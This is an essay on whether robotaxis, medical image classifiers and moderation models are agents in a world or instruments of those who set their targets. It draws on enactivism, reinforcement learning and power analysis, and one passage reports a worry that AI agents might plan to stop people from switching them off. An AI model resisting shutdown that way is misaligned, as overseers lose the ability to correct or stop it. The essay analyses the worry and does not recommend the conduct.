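# How deployed AI systems relate to their environments and to the objectives imposed on them

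## The question and the terms it needs

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to drive cars, read medical images and remove posts from social networks. Most of these systems learned their behaviour from large sets of examples rather than following rules a programmer wrote. People chose a measure of success for each one. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what these systems are. Some hold that such a system encounters a real world and acts on it, with its measure of success as its goal. Others hold that it is an instrument, and that people's choices about what it aims at and what it learned from carry existing power relations into its outputs.

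On the morning of January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

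We can describe this as an agent meeting an unclear situation, seeking advice and acting on it, or as a firm's product running the firm's software and carrying out a driving policy the firm had chosen, with a human supplying the missing input. Waymo uses both kinds of description. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, about earlier encounters with school buses, the company writes that its software "reasoned that it should proceed". It also writes that it designed the cars to avoid holding up buses, and that it owns every car affected. Both descriptions are factually accurate, but they differ over what sort of thing the car is and where to look for the explanation when it does the wrong thing.

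### The working terms

A system's *environment* is everything outside it that supplies its inputs and can change in response to its outputs. Its *objective* is the quantity or rule that scores its outputs in training, or that it uses to choose among actions in use. The *target* is the recorded variable that a model learns to predict. Model builders often care about something that nobody recorded directly, so they use a *proxy*, a target that stands in for it. For example, they might use next year's medical costs in place of how ill a patient is. The *training corpus* is the set of examples the model learns from, often labeled by people. A system operates in a *closed loop* if its outputs change what it senses next, and in an *open loop* otherwise.

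| | Driving | Diagnosis | Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The road and everyone on it | The hospital, with its scanners, patients and staff | The platform and the people who post there |
| Objective | A cost that combines collision risk, delay and harsh braking | The gap between the model's output and the label on each scan | The gap between the model's score and the raters' verdict |
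| Target | Where another car went in the next few seconds | The finding in a radiologist's report | Whether raters called a comment toxic |
| Proxy | What human drivers did, in place of what was safe | The reported finding, in place of the disease | The raters' verdict, in place of harm to readers |
| Training corpus | Logs of past drives | Past scans and their reports | Past comments and their ratings |
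| Loop | Closed: braking changes the next camera image | Open: a flag on one scan leaves the next patient's scan as it was | Open for a single post, closed over months if users change their wording to get past the filter |

Whether a loop counts as open can depend on the length of time considered. Suppose a hospital retrains its X-ray model on reports that doctors wrote while looking at the model's flags. The model's outputs still don't affect the scans, but they now affect its training data through the reports.

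Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, divides a machine-learning system into a training sample, a training engine and a learned model. The training objective belongs to the engine, which compares the model's outputs with the target, adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap, and repeats. Once the developers stop training, the model just maps inputs to outputs and does not pursue the training objective. A moderation model might give a post a score of 0.83, but what happens to the post depends on a threshold that the platform's staff set and can change without touching the model. Ratti also distinguishes a system's task, its bare output, from the goal that the output serves, such as approving a mortgage application, and argues that the goal generally lies outside the machine-learning system.

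Other systems do apply an objective in use. Driving software may score several possible manoeuvres and carry out the one that scores highest. Such a rule can go wrong even if nobody has changed it. Waymo says its cars already had the feature that keeps them out of the way of buses, and the trouble began when a software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do.

There is also a limit on what an objective can express. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial from numerical rewards, the designer states the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each experience. The system maximises the expected total, usually with later rewards counting for less. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) point out that only the ranking these numbers produce has meaning. If *u* is a utility function, then *au* + *b* (with *a* positive)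 ranks every option in the same order. They also restate a theorem that Abel and others proved in 2021, which says that in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some way of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward function can reproduce if it depends only on the current state.

For example, suppose a car drives two stretches of road and may keep left or right, but must keep to the same side on both. Let the rewards for keeping left and right be L1 and R1 on the first stretch, and L2 and R2 on the second. The two acceptable policies earn L1 + L2 and R1 + R2, and the two unacceptable ones earn L1 + R2 and R1 + L2. The two pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the designer picks. (Discounting the second stretch only rescales L2 and R2.) Once someone notices the problem,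 the designer can fix it by including which side the car took earlier in its current state.

### Four senses of having a world

People who ask whether a machine "has a world" may be asking whether it is causally coupled to its environment, whether it represents that environment, whether it has goals, or whether anything is at stake for it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

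Every system in this field is coupled to its environment, but so is a motion-sensitive light switch. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) uses the switch as an example of something that responds to outside stimuli but has hardly any agency.

Representation further requires that something inside the system stand for features of its surroundings and guide what it does. Chai and Railton give the simple example of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room by wandering around it. A *world model* is a representation that also lets a system predict how its environment changes, including in response to its own actions. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given trained system has one.

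Abel and Ho describe a well-known test from animal psychology for whether an animal is pursuing a goal. Experimenters teach a rat where to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after only a little training, they take this as evidence that it had a goal; if it keeps going there, it may have had only a habit. A driverless car does well on the analogous test because it plans a new route when a passenger changes the destination. A conventional toxicity classifier does badly because, when the platform changes what it wants removed, the classifier keeps giving the same scores until someone retrains it.

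*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) uses the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which shows what it means to have something at stake. The bacterium's metabolism produces the bacterium's own parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because it must keep producing these parts to exist, not because anyone assigned those values. By this standard, a car that fails to reach its destination has lost nothing of its own, although its passenger and owner may have.

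The four senses are not successive levels with stakes at the top, because the bacterium has a stake but nothing much like a map. The car does have a map, but it has no stake if Barandiaran and Almendros are right about what a stake requires.

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt* combines several of these senses. It means the part of an organism's surroundings that it can sense and act on, as they matter to that organism. His example in *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934) is the tick. After mating, the eyeless female climbs to the tip of a twig, guided by her skin's sensitivity to light. There she waits for the smell of butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, and lets go when it reaches her. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot and burrows in, but if it is cold, she has missed and must climb again. Each act puts her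 in reach of the next cue, and the mammal's colour, voice and species make no difference to what she does.

Von Uexküll adds that ticks in experiments with artificial membranes would drink any fluid of the right temperature. In a wood, warm liquid under a skin is blood, but in a laboratory it may be something else. Warmth serves the tick roughly as a proxy serves a model, and it fails in the same way, when somebody changes the surroundings so that the cue no longer accompanies the thing it stood for.

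If the definition of an Umwelt leaves out the words "as they matter to that organism", an Umwelt is the part of the surroundings that a set of sensors picks up, and machines have one. Bentley, Lim and Ishikawa (2025), in *Situating AI Agents in their World*, use roughly this sense. They give different groups of language-model agents different versions of one document, so that no working agent sees all of it. The concept is harder to apply to machines when those words are kept. Emmeche (2001), in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, distinguishes an organism's habitat as an outside observer describes it, its niche or function in the ecosystem, and its Umwelt, the world as the organism itself experiences it. He argues that robots are only partly situated in their surroundings because they do not experience an Umwelt in the full sense.

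Von Uexküll would have gone further. In a later translation of the same book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, he calls all machines "no more than aids for human beings", and automobiles are on his list. (That translation renders *Umwelt* as "environment"; here the two words keep their separate meanings.)

### Which positions can stand together

The *agency view* holds that some deployed systems are agents, to a degree, because they represent an environment and pursue goals in it. Chai and Railton grade systems on seven capacities, including representation, planning and learning. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, likewise describes a system's agency with a profile instead of a yes-or-no answer. The *enactive objection* is that a system has no world of its own unless its goals arise from its own need to maintain itself. The *instrument view* holds that AI systems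 are tools and that only their makers and users act. *Power analysis* examines who chose a system's targets and data, who gains from them and who loses. Timaite and Castelle take a related approach in *Agents Without Agency*, disputing the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual.

Power analysis is compatible with all the other views. An employee is an agent but still works towards a target that the employer set, so even if the car in Austin were proved to be an agent, the question of who set its target would remain. The enactive objection and the agency view also overlap more than their names suggest. A person can accept that the car has representations and goals but deny that it has a stake, and much of the remaining disagreement is about how strictly to define "agent". The enactive objection also doesn't imply the instrument view. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that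 large language models are autonomous agents, but they also think it is a mistake to dismiss them as mere statistical processors, because they believe the models alter human agency in a way that no earlier tool did.

The agency view and the instrument view contradict each other, since the car acts, at least a little, on the first view and only people act on the second. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) offer a way to soften this contradiction in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that nobody can attribute agency to a system without first choosing a frame, which determines the system's boundary, which variables count as causes, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. Without this choice, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. The car in Austin is a candidate for an agent if the boundary is drawn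 around it alone, but it looks more like a component if the boundary also includes the remote worker and Waymo.

Both descriptions could then be true, each in its own frame. That would not make the frames equally good, and Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing among them are defensible. An enactivist could also reply that the bacterium makes its own membrane, so at least one sort of boundary does not depend on an observer to draw it.

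Arguments at this level can go on for a long time without touching a particular system. Five questions bring them down to the six cases from driving, diagnosis and moderation:

1. What can the system register? The tick cannot respond to the colour of a mammal, and a classifier that receives only the text of a comment cannot respond to who wrote it.
2. Do its outputs change its later inputs? Where they do not, talk of acting in a world has little to hold on to. Chai and Railton note that people do not usually count image classifiers as agents, because these only predict and categorise.
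3. Who chose the target? Chai and Railton accept that humans outside the system mostly specify its goals, as when a passenger names a destination. But the passenger does not decide how the car weighs a delay against a stop arm.
4. Whose records and interests do the target and the data carry? A training corpus consists largely of what particular people once wrote down, for purposes of their own.
5. What happens when the target or the surroundings change? This is the moved water again. A system that adjusts by itself gives the agency view some support, while one that carries on as before until engineers retrain it looks more like a tool.

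## The argument that these systems are agents in a world, and the objection that their goals are not their own

The agency view has several versions, which differ on which machines count as agents. In 2004, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders proposed a permissive version with three criteria: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. A system is interactive if it changes its state in response to a stimulus, autonomous if it can also change its state without one, and adaptable if it can change the rules that take it from one state to the next. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) takes up the same three criteria but concludes that present AI systems are not agents, so the criteria alone do not settle whether a system is an agent.

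One reason is that Floridi and Sanders apply it at a "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer has chosen for describing a system. Suppose a spam filter adjusts itself whenever a user corrects it. The user sees its behaviour change with experience, but a programmer who reads the code sees a fixed rule for making adjustments and may conclude that the filter is not adaptable. The chapter *levels of abstraction and morality* criticises Floridi and Sanders for resting even moral agency on a choice of level.

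In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) looks instead at how a system came to behave as it does, which does not depend on the observer. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. A bird, for example, has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view. It pecks at some, likes them, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. For Dretske, the pecking is now an action because the visual state causes it, and came to do so because it indicates pellets. A thermostat performs no actions, because its manufacturer built in the connection between its low-temperature state and the heating, which it did not learn.

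Butlin objects that this theory would also count AlexNet as an agent. AlexNet is a 2012 image classifier that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Training gave it an internal pattern that correlates with pandas and causes the output "panda", for the reason Dretske requires. But AlexNet does not seem to pursue any goal.

According to Butlin, AlexNet makes no use of the effects of its outputs. It was trained by supervised learning, in which it received the correct label after each picture and its answer did not affect which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward, which does not reveal the best output, and each output affects the next input. To do well, the system must learn which outputs put it in a position to get more reward later. Butlin counts a system as an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively as a result of learning and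 the process that produces them is sensitive to this instrumental value.

One method he discusses, Q-learning, makes the sensitivity easy to see. Q(*s*, *a*) is the system's running estimate of the total reward to come if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each step it adjusts that estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)

where R is the reward it has just received, γ is a discount factor, and Q(*s′*, *a′*) is its estimate for the best action in the new state.

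Suppose a simulated car can creep forward in its lane for a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or change lanes for no reward and then take an exit for a reward of 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects each estimate by the whole error. The first time the car changes lanes, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the estimate for changing lanes stays at 0. The car then takes the exit, which raises the estimate for exiting to 10. The next time it changes lanes, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for changing lanes is now 9, compared with 1 for creeping forward, so the system will pass up the immediate reward to reach the exit. AlexNet's training could not have produced this kind of behavior, because it treats every picture separately.

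Supervised learning can train a system to copy the recorded choices of a reinforcement learner. Butlin holds that the copy is not an agent, however well it matches the original, because its training did not use the outcomes of those choices. The definition therefore has the odd consequence that, of two robotaxis that drive alike, one that learned from rewards in simulation could be an agent while one that learned only by imitating human drivers would not be.

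Many real cars fall between these. Butlin does not think that planning with a model supplied by programmers is enough for agency, since it involves no learning. But a car that has learned to predict how other drivers will react to its manoeuvres, and chooses among them by scoring the predicted results, has roughly the combination he describes as a route to agency for a hypothetical chatbot. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further and argues that reinforcement learners that search ahead with a model of their environment can reasonably count as acting for reasons.

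### Scoring three systems

Dung draws no sharp line of this kind. His profile has five dimensions, which are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. He takes minimal goal-directedness from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a goal if attributing one helps people predict or understand what it does. It helps to think of a chess program as wanting the opponent's queen, but not to think of a pocket calculator as wanting the right answer, because there is no state that the calculator keeps seeking out. Efficacy is the power to affect the world without a person in between, so a model that only advises a radiologist has none. Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. Dung proposes that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons are together enough for it, and leaves open whether they are also necessary. He treats Butlin's forward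 search as an advanced form of goal-directedness rather than as part of intentionality.

Chai and Railton list seven capacities that overlap with these, but put more weight on how the capacities work together. An agent represents its situation and its options, assigns each option an expected value, picks one, and corrects its expectations when the result surprises it. Even a sponge larva does some of this as it swims towards light and looks for a place to anchor on a reef. A grain of sand carried by a current might follow the same path, but the explanation would be different.

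Their definitions are clear enough to score a robotaxi, an image classifier such as an X-ray model, and a conventional moderation model that rates posts:

| Capacity | Robotaxi | Image classifier | Moderation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation of surroundings, own state and options | High: other road users, its own position and speed, possible manoeuvres | Partial: features of the image, nothing about itself | Partial: features of the text, nothing about itself |
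| Goal-directedness | High, for a destination the passenger names and costs the firm set | None in use | None in use |
| Expectation | Present: it values manoeuvres by their predicted results | None: a probability of pneumonia is not a value for doing anything | None: a toxicity score is not one either |
| Decision-making | Present | None: a doctor decides | None, or a fixed response if staff attach a removal threshold |
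| Planning and self-monitoring | Present, from the next few seconds to the whole route | None | None |
| Learning | Limited: it revises its guess about a cyclist, but lasting changes come from engineers | None in use | None in use |
| Autonomy | High, with remote workers to consult | Low: it has few capacities to exercise | Low, for the same reason |

The classifier and the moderation model get nearly the same scores and differ mainly in what people have connected to their outputs. A moderation model with a removal threshold can take down a million posts without anyone looking at them, but it responds to each one much as a motion-sensitive switch responds to a passer-by. A system's effect on people is therefore a poor guide to its agency.

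Of the robotaxi's entries, an opponent will dispute the ones for goals. Present AI agents are mostly free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans, but Chai and Railton do not think this disqualifies them as agents, because they think the general idea of agency does not require goals to come from any particular source.

### The enactive objection

Barandiaran and Almendros concede that large language models can comfortably count as agents if having a mind is a matter of drawing inferences from representations of the world. They reject that starting point because they think it loses the difference between an action and an event. If the wind blows someone into a bicycle, that is an event and not an action like reaching for it, even if they wanted the bicycle.

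Their own account has three conditions, each building on the last. *Individuality* means a system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so marks itself off from its surroundings. This gives rise to *normativity*, because the system would fall apart without certain things. Those things are therefore good for it, and its behaviour has to be sensitive to that. *Interactional asymmetry* means the system is the source of its exchanges with its surroundings. A hospital patient satisfies the other two conditions, but when a nurse provides the care the patient needs, the nurse is the one acting. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces the same idea from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

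Barandiaran and Almendros then apply their criteria to ChatGPT. It fails individuality because people and equipment outside it keep it in existence. It is even unclear whether the individual would be the text in the window, the blocks of arithmetic that transform the text, or the hardware underneath. It fails normativity because its error function came from outside and nothing threatens it if it answers badly. They added in 2024 that models often find mistakes in their own output when asked to look, but don't notice them otherwise. Newer models that reason at length before answering do catch some of their own mistakes, but this doesn't affect the point about threat. The verdict on asymmetry is mixed because a chatbot waits for a prompt, but developers can add memory and tools that let it prompt itself.

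A robotaxi meets the asymmetry condition better than ChatGPT does, because it senses and steers for hours without anyone prompting it. It meets the other conditions no better, because depot staff charge and repair it, and it would not physically fall apart if it took a wrong turn.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, uses the same idea to argue that nobody should call an algorithm an agent. A cell's basic goal is to keep making itself, and nobody gave it that goal. Jaeger accepts that algorithms can have purposes, a degree of autonomy and models of the physical world, citing self-driving cars as an example. But he holds that they always act on behalf of the people who supplied their instructions, objectives and data.

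Jaeger also argues that organisms live in a *large world*, where information is scarce and misleading and much of the difficulty is working out what the problem is. An algorithm, he argues, works in a *small world* of well-defined data and cannot step outside the categories it came with. The car in Austin fits this description fairly well, since it asked its remote worker a yes-or-no question about a category it already had. Chai and Railton's example of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and found moves that nobody had taught it, doesn't answer Jaeger's argument, because chess is a very small world. In traffic, though, his claim becomes one of degree. Roads produce situations that no engineer listed, and testing is needed to find out whether a car copes with them.

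Formosa and colleagues argue more directly from the source of a system's goals. They describe machine learning systems as working within "pre-programmed objectives", so their goal-directedness is more apparent than real. A driverless car has what they call basic machine autonomy because, unlike a remote-controlled car, it follows a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings without a person steering it. Full autonomy would require it to have its own values and be able to reflect on them.

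Dung appeals to Dennett, and so do Formosa and colleagues, but they reach opposite conclusions. On Dennett's view, a goal is real if attributing it captures a pattern in behaviour that we would otherwise miss. For example, someone who says that a car is heading for the airport can predict its next ten turns, including a detour around a closed road. If Formosa and colleagues want to call this goal only apparent, they need a different theory of goals, and the enactive one is the obvious candidate.

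*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) comes from inside the field that the objection is aimed at, since Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. The paper distinguishes between evaluating one's own behaviour and doing so by one's own standards. A supervised classifier does neither, because it cannot tell whether an answer was right unless someone supplies the label. A control system tracks how far it is from a target. A reinforcement learner assesses whole stretches of behaviour by their results, but its standard is still a reward function that someone else wrote. Researchers have built systems that reward themselves for learning something new, but Rafiee and Sutton think that even these are not autonomous in the enactive sense.

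*The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri, 2026) reads machine learning through Martin Heidegger's philosophy, which gives the objection a different vocabulary. Using terms from Heidegger's lectures of 1929–1930, it contrasts human beings, who are "world-forming", with machines, which are "world-less". On Shakeri's reading, machines lack what Heidegger called *Care*, the structure of human existence through which things matter to us. A model might give one interpretation a probability of 60% and another 40%, but it could not recognise that a situation calls for commitment instead of a probability, or that optimising was the wrong thing to do.

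Shakeri offers this as an interpretation to help engineers see what they are assuming, and says explicitly that it does not prove that human and machine structures correspond. It also requires much more than the enactive conditions do. A bacterium cannot ask whether swimming towards sugar is worthwhile either. If having a world required questioning one's goals, most of the organisms that enactivists start from would have no world.

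### Testing the imposed-goal argument

If the objection is only that the systems' goals came from outside, it would also mean that many human goals are not people's own. Natural selection gave people hunger and the fear of falling, and parents and schools supplied many of their later goals. Chai and Railton argue that long selection favoured sociable feelings in humans, that AI agents have had no such history, and that the "upbringing" of AI agents therefore needs as much attention as that of children. They think this difference makes AI agents riskier, but they do not infer from it that the agents have no goals.

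A defender of the objection could say that an engineer has purposes that the machine serves, while natural selection has no purposes. This is part of what Jaeger means by "on behalf of". But people also serve the purposes of their parents and employers, and a human taxi driver who acts on behalf of a passenger is still an agent. The driver can refuse a fare or quit, and Jaeger mentions that organisms can refuse to act. The ability to refuse matters for autonomy, but requiring it for basic agency would be too demanding, for the same reason that Shakeri's test was.

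Formosa and colleagues make a comparison that I think works against them, or at least against half of their conclusion.

Some who argue that AI systems are agents liken them to people who grew up under strong oppressive socialisation, because others imposed values on both and neither can critically revise them. On some theories such people lack full autonomy, but they still cook, travel and argue, and nobody denies that they are agents.

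The enactivists have a better answer, which is that their argument depends on what a system needs now to keep existing, not on where its goals came from. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium will fall apart without it, whatever its ancestors went through. A car won't fall apart if it fails to reach the airport, so arriving there isn't good for the car in that sense.

Butlin's version of the agency view depends on a system's past, unlike the careful form of the enactive objection. In an old thought experiment, a perfect replica of a living adult forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that the replica would not be an agent at first, because it has no history of learning. By the definition that Barandiaran and Almendros use, it apparently would be one, because it breathes, metabolises and looks after itself. Dung counts neutrality about origins as a virtue in a theory of agency,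 but this does not refute the enactivists, who can be neutral about origins and still insist on self-maintenance. Dung also assumes that artificial agents are possible, on the grounds that a theory which excluded them could not compare them, but enactivists need not grant this assumption.

The appeal to self-maintenance also has difficulties, because people give up their health, and sometimes their lives, for things that do nothing to keep their bodies going. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that habits can form a second self-sustaining network on top of metabolism. On their account, a philosopher struggles to write a paper correctly because she is sustaining her identity as a philosopher, which sets the standards she tries to meet. This is plausible about people, but it makes norms less dependent on biology. If a network of habits can generate norms, it is fair to ask whether a network of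 learned behaviours in a machine could too.

Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, but suggest three candidates: battery state, hardware integrity and learned competence. A robotaxi that drives to a charger when its battery runs low already maintains the first. An enactivist can point out that a car with a flat battery is still a car and will run again once someone charges it, whereas a bacterium that starves ceases to exist. Engineers could reduce this difference by building a machine that permanently loses its skills unless it keeps finding power and practice.

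It is unclear what the objectors should say about such a machine. If they accept it as an agent, they concede that engineers can install a stake and that a goal's outside origin is no obstacle to agency. If they reject it because someone designed it that way, they are back to the argument from origins. Jaeger would probably do neither, because he denies that any purely algorithmic system could have the right organisation, even inside a robot. He expects that artificial general intelligence, if it ever arrives, will come from a biological laboratory.

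### Systems that have stopped learning

Many deployed models do not change while in use, which is a separate worry from the one about goals. It looks serious under Floridi and Sanders's criteria, because a frozen model cannot change its own rules. Formosa and colleagues similarly object that language models do not adapt to new contexts.

Butlin concludes that freezing makes no difference to agency. He holds that an action is an output with the right kind of cause, and a frozen reinforcement learner still acts as it does because of what it learned about consequences. He admits that the alternative view, that only systems that can still learn are agents, has some appeal. Human cases favour Butlin, since a person who can no longer form lasting memories may still cross the street to buy bread. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves compare GPT to the hero of the film *Memento*, who has this condition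 and regains his agency through notes and photographs.

Freezing a system makes it a worse agent. Rafiee and Sutton stress that the world is far larger than anything a system can store, so that a system that stops learning will gradually become less suited to its surroundings. A self-driving car that no longer learns can track a cyclist from moment to moment and still make the same mistake at the same junction every day. Engineers at the company make the lasting correction when they look at the logs and release new software. A single system with all of Chai and Railton's capacities may therefore have to include both the car and the company.

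### How much of the dispute is about a word

Barandiaran and Almendros have a scheme of terms that shows how close the two sides are. Machines carry out *operations* and individuals perform *actions*, and a *task* is something that either can do. In the same scheme only individuals have *purposes*, but machines and individuals can both have *goals*. An enactivist can therefore say that a robotaxi performs the task of driving to the airport and has that as its goal. Dung would say that it is an agent to some degree. They agree about what the car senses, how it selects a manoeuvre, who wrote its cost function and whether it has a metabolism. What remains between them, as far as the car's behaviour goes, is whether to use the word "agent" for it. (Rainer Mühlhoff would drop the word for other reasons, to do with whom it lets off the hook.)

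Some of the dispute is about more than wording. Causal tests of agency can check whether a system's behaviour would change if its actions had different effects, and the result does not depend on whether anyone calls the system an agent. The sources also disagree about self-protection. Jaeger says that machines have no intrinsic drive to preserve themselves. Chai and Railton worry that AI agents may form sub-plans to prevent people from interfering with them, simply because a system cannot reach its goal once someone has switched it off. Both can be right, since a system with nothing to lose from being shut down could still resist it, provided that it plans well enough and nobody has told it not to. The lack of a stake is therefore no reassurance.

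### What follows for moral status

A *moral patient* is a being that matters for its own sake and that people can wrong. According to Dung, the dominant view ties this status to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, writes that sentience is arguably sufficient for being a moral patient and may be necessary. Formosa and colleagues hold that consciousness is necessary, but they think a future machine without it might make ethical decisions well enough to be a limited kind of moral agent. Such a machine would have duties towards others even though nobody could wrong it.

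None of the measures of agency described above requires consciousness. Dung leaves it out because including it would turn every dispute about consciousness into a dispute about agency. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have experiences. So a robotaxi could score highly on planning and goal-directedness without having any experiences, and on the dominant view its owner would not wrong it by scrapping it.

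Dung lists Jonathan Birch, Nicolas Delon, Shelly Kagan, François Kammerer and Ali Ladak as having expressed sympathy for the idea that some form of agency suffices for moral status without consciousness, though he does not endorse it himself. Minimal goal-directedness would not suffice, because a system can seek out a state without its success mattering to it in any moral sense. Long-term planning gives a system interests in its own future, which could bear on whether it is wrong to destroy it, but leaves open whether those interests count morally. Dung finds a more promising candidate in Birch's work, the capacity to reflect on one's interests and endorse them. A being that does this cares about its own interests. None of the three systems in the table does this.

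Corporations are a useful comparison. Chai and Railton point out that the law already treats them as agents that can pursue goals, break rules and pay fines, although they have no unified mind or moral feelings. If a court wrongs anybody by dissolving a corporation, it is usually the employees, customers or shareholders. The enactive account does not make moral status easier to establish. Unlike any robotaxi, a bacterium has a stake in its own survival, but hardly anyone thinks that we wrong bacteria by boiling water.

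## The argument that these systems are instruments of those who set their targets

If nobody can wrong a robotaxi, its owner may use it purely as a means. Some philosophers think people should regard all present AI this way. Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, call AI systems "intelligent tools", which are used only after people have decided what to pursue and how. A machine-learning system may reach a goal in a way its designers did not foresee, but it cannot consider whether it ought to pursue that goal.

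An earlier form of this idea appears in Aristotle's defense of slavery. He supposed that some people could follow reasons but not deliberate, and so needed a master, yet he admitted that observers could not tell these people from anyone else. Ober and Tasioulas treat the failure of his argument as a warning. They argue that if engineers built a machine with human powers of reason, it would be wrong to use it as a tool, even if people still had the power to do so. Their instrument view therefore applies only to AI as it stood in 2024 and as they expected it to develop soon.

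Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, defends the instrument view against the rival views of AI as a competitor and as a collaborator. She holds that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on it, and that machines cannot currently do this. A robotaxi scores well on several of Chai and Railton's seven capacities and might meet part of her standard, but it would still fail on reflection.

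Margaryan adds that AI *should* remain firmly under human control. This advice would be unnecessary for a hammer. It makes sense only if an AI system might do things its users did not intend, or if people might hand over decisions they ought to keep. Ober and Tasioulas accept that AI can produce outcomes that its designers and users do not fully control or predict. Calling AI a tool therefore partly describes it and partly recommends how to treat it.

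### Whose purposes the tool serves

The people affected by an AI system have different purposes. A robotaxi's passenger wants to reach the airport, the firm wants its fleet to earn money, and a child stepping off a school bus wants to cross the road safely. Someone at the firm decided how the car weighs these purposes against each other, and an analysis of power begins with that decision. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, gave the classic argument for this approach. He wrote that people who talk only about tools and their uses will miss the effects that designers built in before anyone used them.

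One of his examples is the Chicago reaper factory of Cyrus McCormick II, which in the mid-1880s spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines. They made worse castings than the old process, at a higher cost, and McCormick abandoned them after three years. But unskilled workers could run them, and by then he had used them to get rid of the skilled men who had organised the local union. The purchase would look like a mistake to anyone who judged the machines only by their castings.

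Winner thinks a technology can be political in this way without anyone intending it. Designers shut disabled people out of buses and buildings mostly through neglect. University of California researchers developed a mechanical tomato harvester that saved growers five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose. By the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who thought the developers had intended these results.

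The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff rejects the word "tool". In *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff (2025) calls it a mistake to think that owners can define and control what an artefact is for, because technologies keep going beyond their original purpose. heise online's *Philosopher*, a news report on one of his talks, gives the example of models from medical research that are later used to evaluate job applicants.

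Defenders of the instrument view are less naive than this criticism suggests. Margaryan warns that people may come to depend on the logic built into tools as well as on the tools themselves. Ober and Tasioulas worry about power collecting in a few companies whose incentives do not obviously match the common good. They also raise environmental harm, citing a 2024 article by the AI scholar Kate Crawford for an estimate that ChatGPT used as much energy as 33,000 households. That harm can affect people who never use the product. These writers use "tool" to describe an ideal that much present practice fails to meet, whereas Mühlhoff thinks the word helps to hide that failure.

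### Six places where power can enter

Winner distinguishes the decision whether to adopt a technology from later decisions about its features. He compares these decisions to passing laws, because people have the most freedom at the start and lose it as they invest money in their choice and get used to it. In a machine-learning system, people choose the problem, the target, the data, the labels, the threshold and who may appeal, and each choice favours some people over others.

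Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh (2025) argue in *AI for Just Work* that AI researchers discuss at length how to build systems but rarely why. They point to a study of 100 highly cited machine-learning papers, which found that the values expressed were performance, generalisation, efficiency and novelty. Justice then tends to be treated as a repair after some harm. Suppose a hospital can afford only one of two projects: software that lets fewer radiologists read the same number of scans, or software that finds patients who never come in for a scan. Both might work perfectly, but the first would help the hospital's budget, while the second would help the missing patients.

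To set a target, developers need a number that somebody has recorded, and organisations record what they have a reason to record. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) mentions researchers at Netflix who tried to train systems to produce good art and measured success by hours of engagement. A short film scores poorly on that measure even if viewers remember it for years.

If a system has several aims, someone must also set their weights. Suppose a car's cost for a manoeuvre is

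*d* + *w* × *r*

where *d* is the delay in seconds, *r* is the probability of a collision and *w* is the weight on collisions. Waiting behind a stopped vehicle takes 20 seconds and carries no risk, while passing it takes no time and carries a risk of 1 in 10,000. The car waits only if *w* is above 200,000, which means treating a collision as worse than about 56 hours of delay. More driving data would improve the estimate of *r*, but would not tell the engineers what *w* ought to be. Passengers in a hurry gain from a low *w*, and pedestrians gain from a high one.

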